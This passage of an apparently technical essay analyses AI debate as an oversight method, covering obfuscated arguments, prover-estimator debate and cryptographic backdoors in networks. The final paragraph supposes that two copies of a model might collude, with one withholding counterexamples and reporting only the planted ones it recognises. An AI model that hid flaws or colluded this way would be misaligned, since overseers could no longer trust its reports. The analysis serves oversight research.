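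For the exhaustive check, T is about 2^n × |C|, so each honest debater would have to run it in full. B would have to point to a false entry in A's list of 2^n verdicts, which is the same as naming a counterexample. When verdicts vary, small increases in each output's chance of failing add up across all the outputs in their effect on the final result, so K can be as large as 2^n and the number of answers needed grows like 2^(2n).

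Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover claims that have a witness, a short piece of evidence that a long but feasible check could confirm. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The witness is a plan for answering the question, with reasons why each step is sound. The debate lets a person check the whole argument by judging only a few points.

The theorem gives the honest debater the witness as part of its input, so it does not count the work of finding the witness. For the universal claim, the witness would have to be a certificate that no counterexample exists. A developer who has kept such a certificate from the design of the network, like the invariants in Necula's proof-carrying code, could defend it in a debate, even if checking some of its steps takes human judgement. Without one, either one debater has to find a certificate or the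 other has to find a counterexample, and the theorem does not count the work of either search.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debates that split a claim into smaller ones have a related problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent exponential time to find. The opponent may know that the argument has a flaw, but it loses if it cannot say where the flaw is.

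Bollig's small network with the threshold at 16 shows how this happens with a universal claim. A debater says that no input gives a bad output, because none that starts with 0 does and none that starts with 1 does. The opponent chooses one of these two statements to dispute, and the debater splits it by the next bit. After eight rounds a single input is left, and the verifier runs the network on it. An opponent who knows that (15, 0), or 11110000 in bits, is a counterexample wins by choosing 1 in the first four rounds and 0 in the last four. An opponent who does not know it has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the right path. With 320 bits and a cryptographic backdoor, both halves look equally plausible in every round, and no efficient opponent can do noticeably better than guessing.

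Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in June 2025 with a method called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, still splits the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks an estimate it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the flaw is so well hidden that the prover cannot find it either, the estimator can spread its doubt over all the smaller claims, and the prover cannot show which estimate is wrong. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

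According to UK AISI, the protocol gives up the counterarguments of the original debate, and an honest prover must be able to estimate probabilities accurately to know which claim to pursue. AISI lists as an open problem how to bring counterarguments back without losing the protection against obfuscated arguments.

It also requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. The universal claim is not stable when split into single inputs. Suppose n = 20 and the estimator gives each of the 1,048,576 inputs an independent 99.9999% chance of being harmless. The chance that all of them are harmless is then only 35%, whereas it would be 100% if each estimate were 100%. The conclusion depends on a difference of one in a million in each estimate, which no estimator could justify by testing a few inputs. The same obstacle rules out the robust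 protocol, and it disappears only if someone finds a different argument for the claim, with fewer and more reliable steps.

### Do the debaters have to be equally able?

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable AI models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. The last assumption worries them most. People need this kind of oversight most when they do not know whether they can trust any model. The 2018 proposal already acknowledged that debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

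In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side wins with a fixed, modest amount of computation, however powerful its opponent is. This solves the problem of unequal ability for tasks whose steps a person could in principle check one by one, because the honest debater can simply carry out the task. It doesn't help with the claim that a network never gives a bad output. To refute that claim, the honest opponent has to find a counterexample, and a prover that planted one may know a secret that no efficient search can recover. Giving both sides the same computing power would not remove that advantage.

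This approach still assumes that one side is truthful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to make this true by rewarding each model for winning debates against the other. After training, their design accepts the first model's output unless the second objects. The incentive to report counterexamples is simple, since the opponent gains by naming a real one and gets nothing for a false alarm. But two copies of one model might share a goal they value more than winning, and the opponent could then withhold a counterexample it has found. Planted counterexamples might not reveal this, because a capable model might recognise them and report only those.
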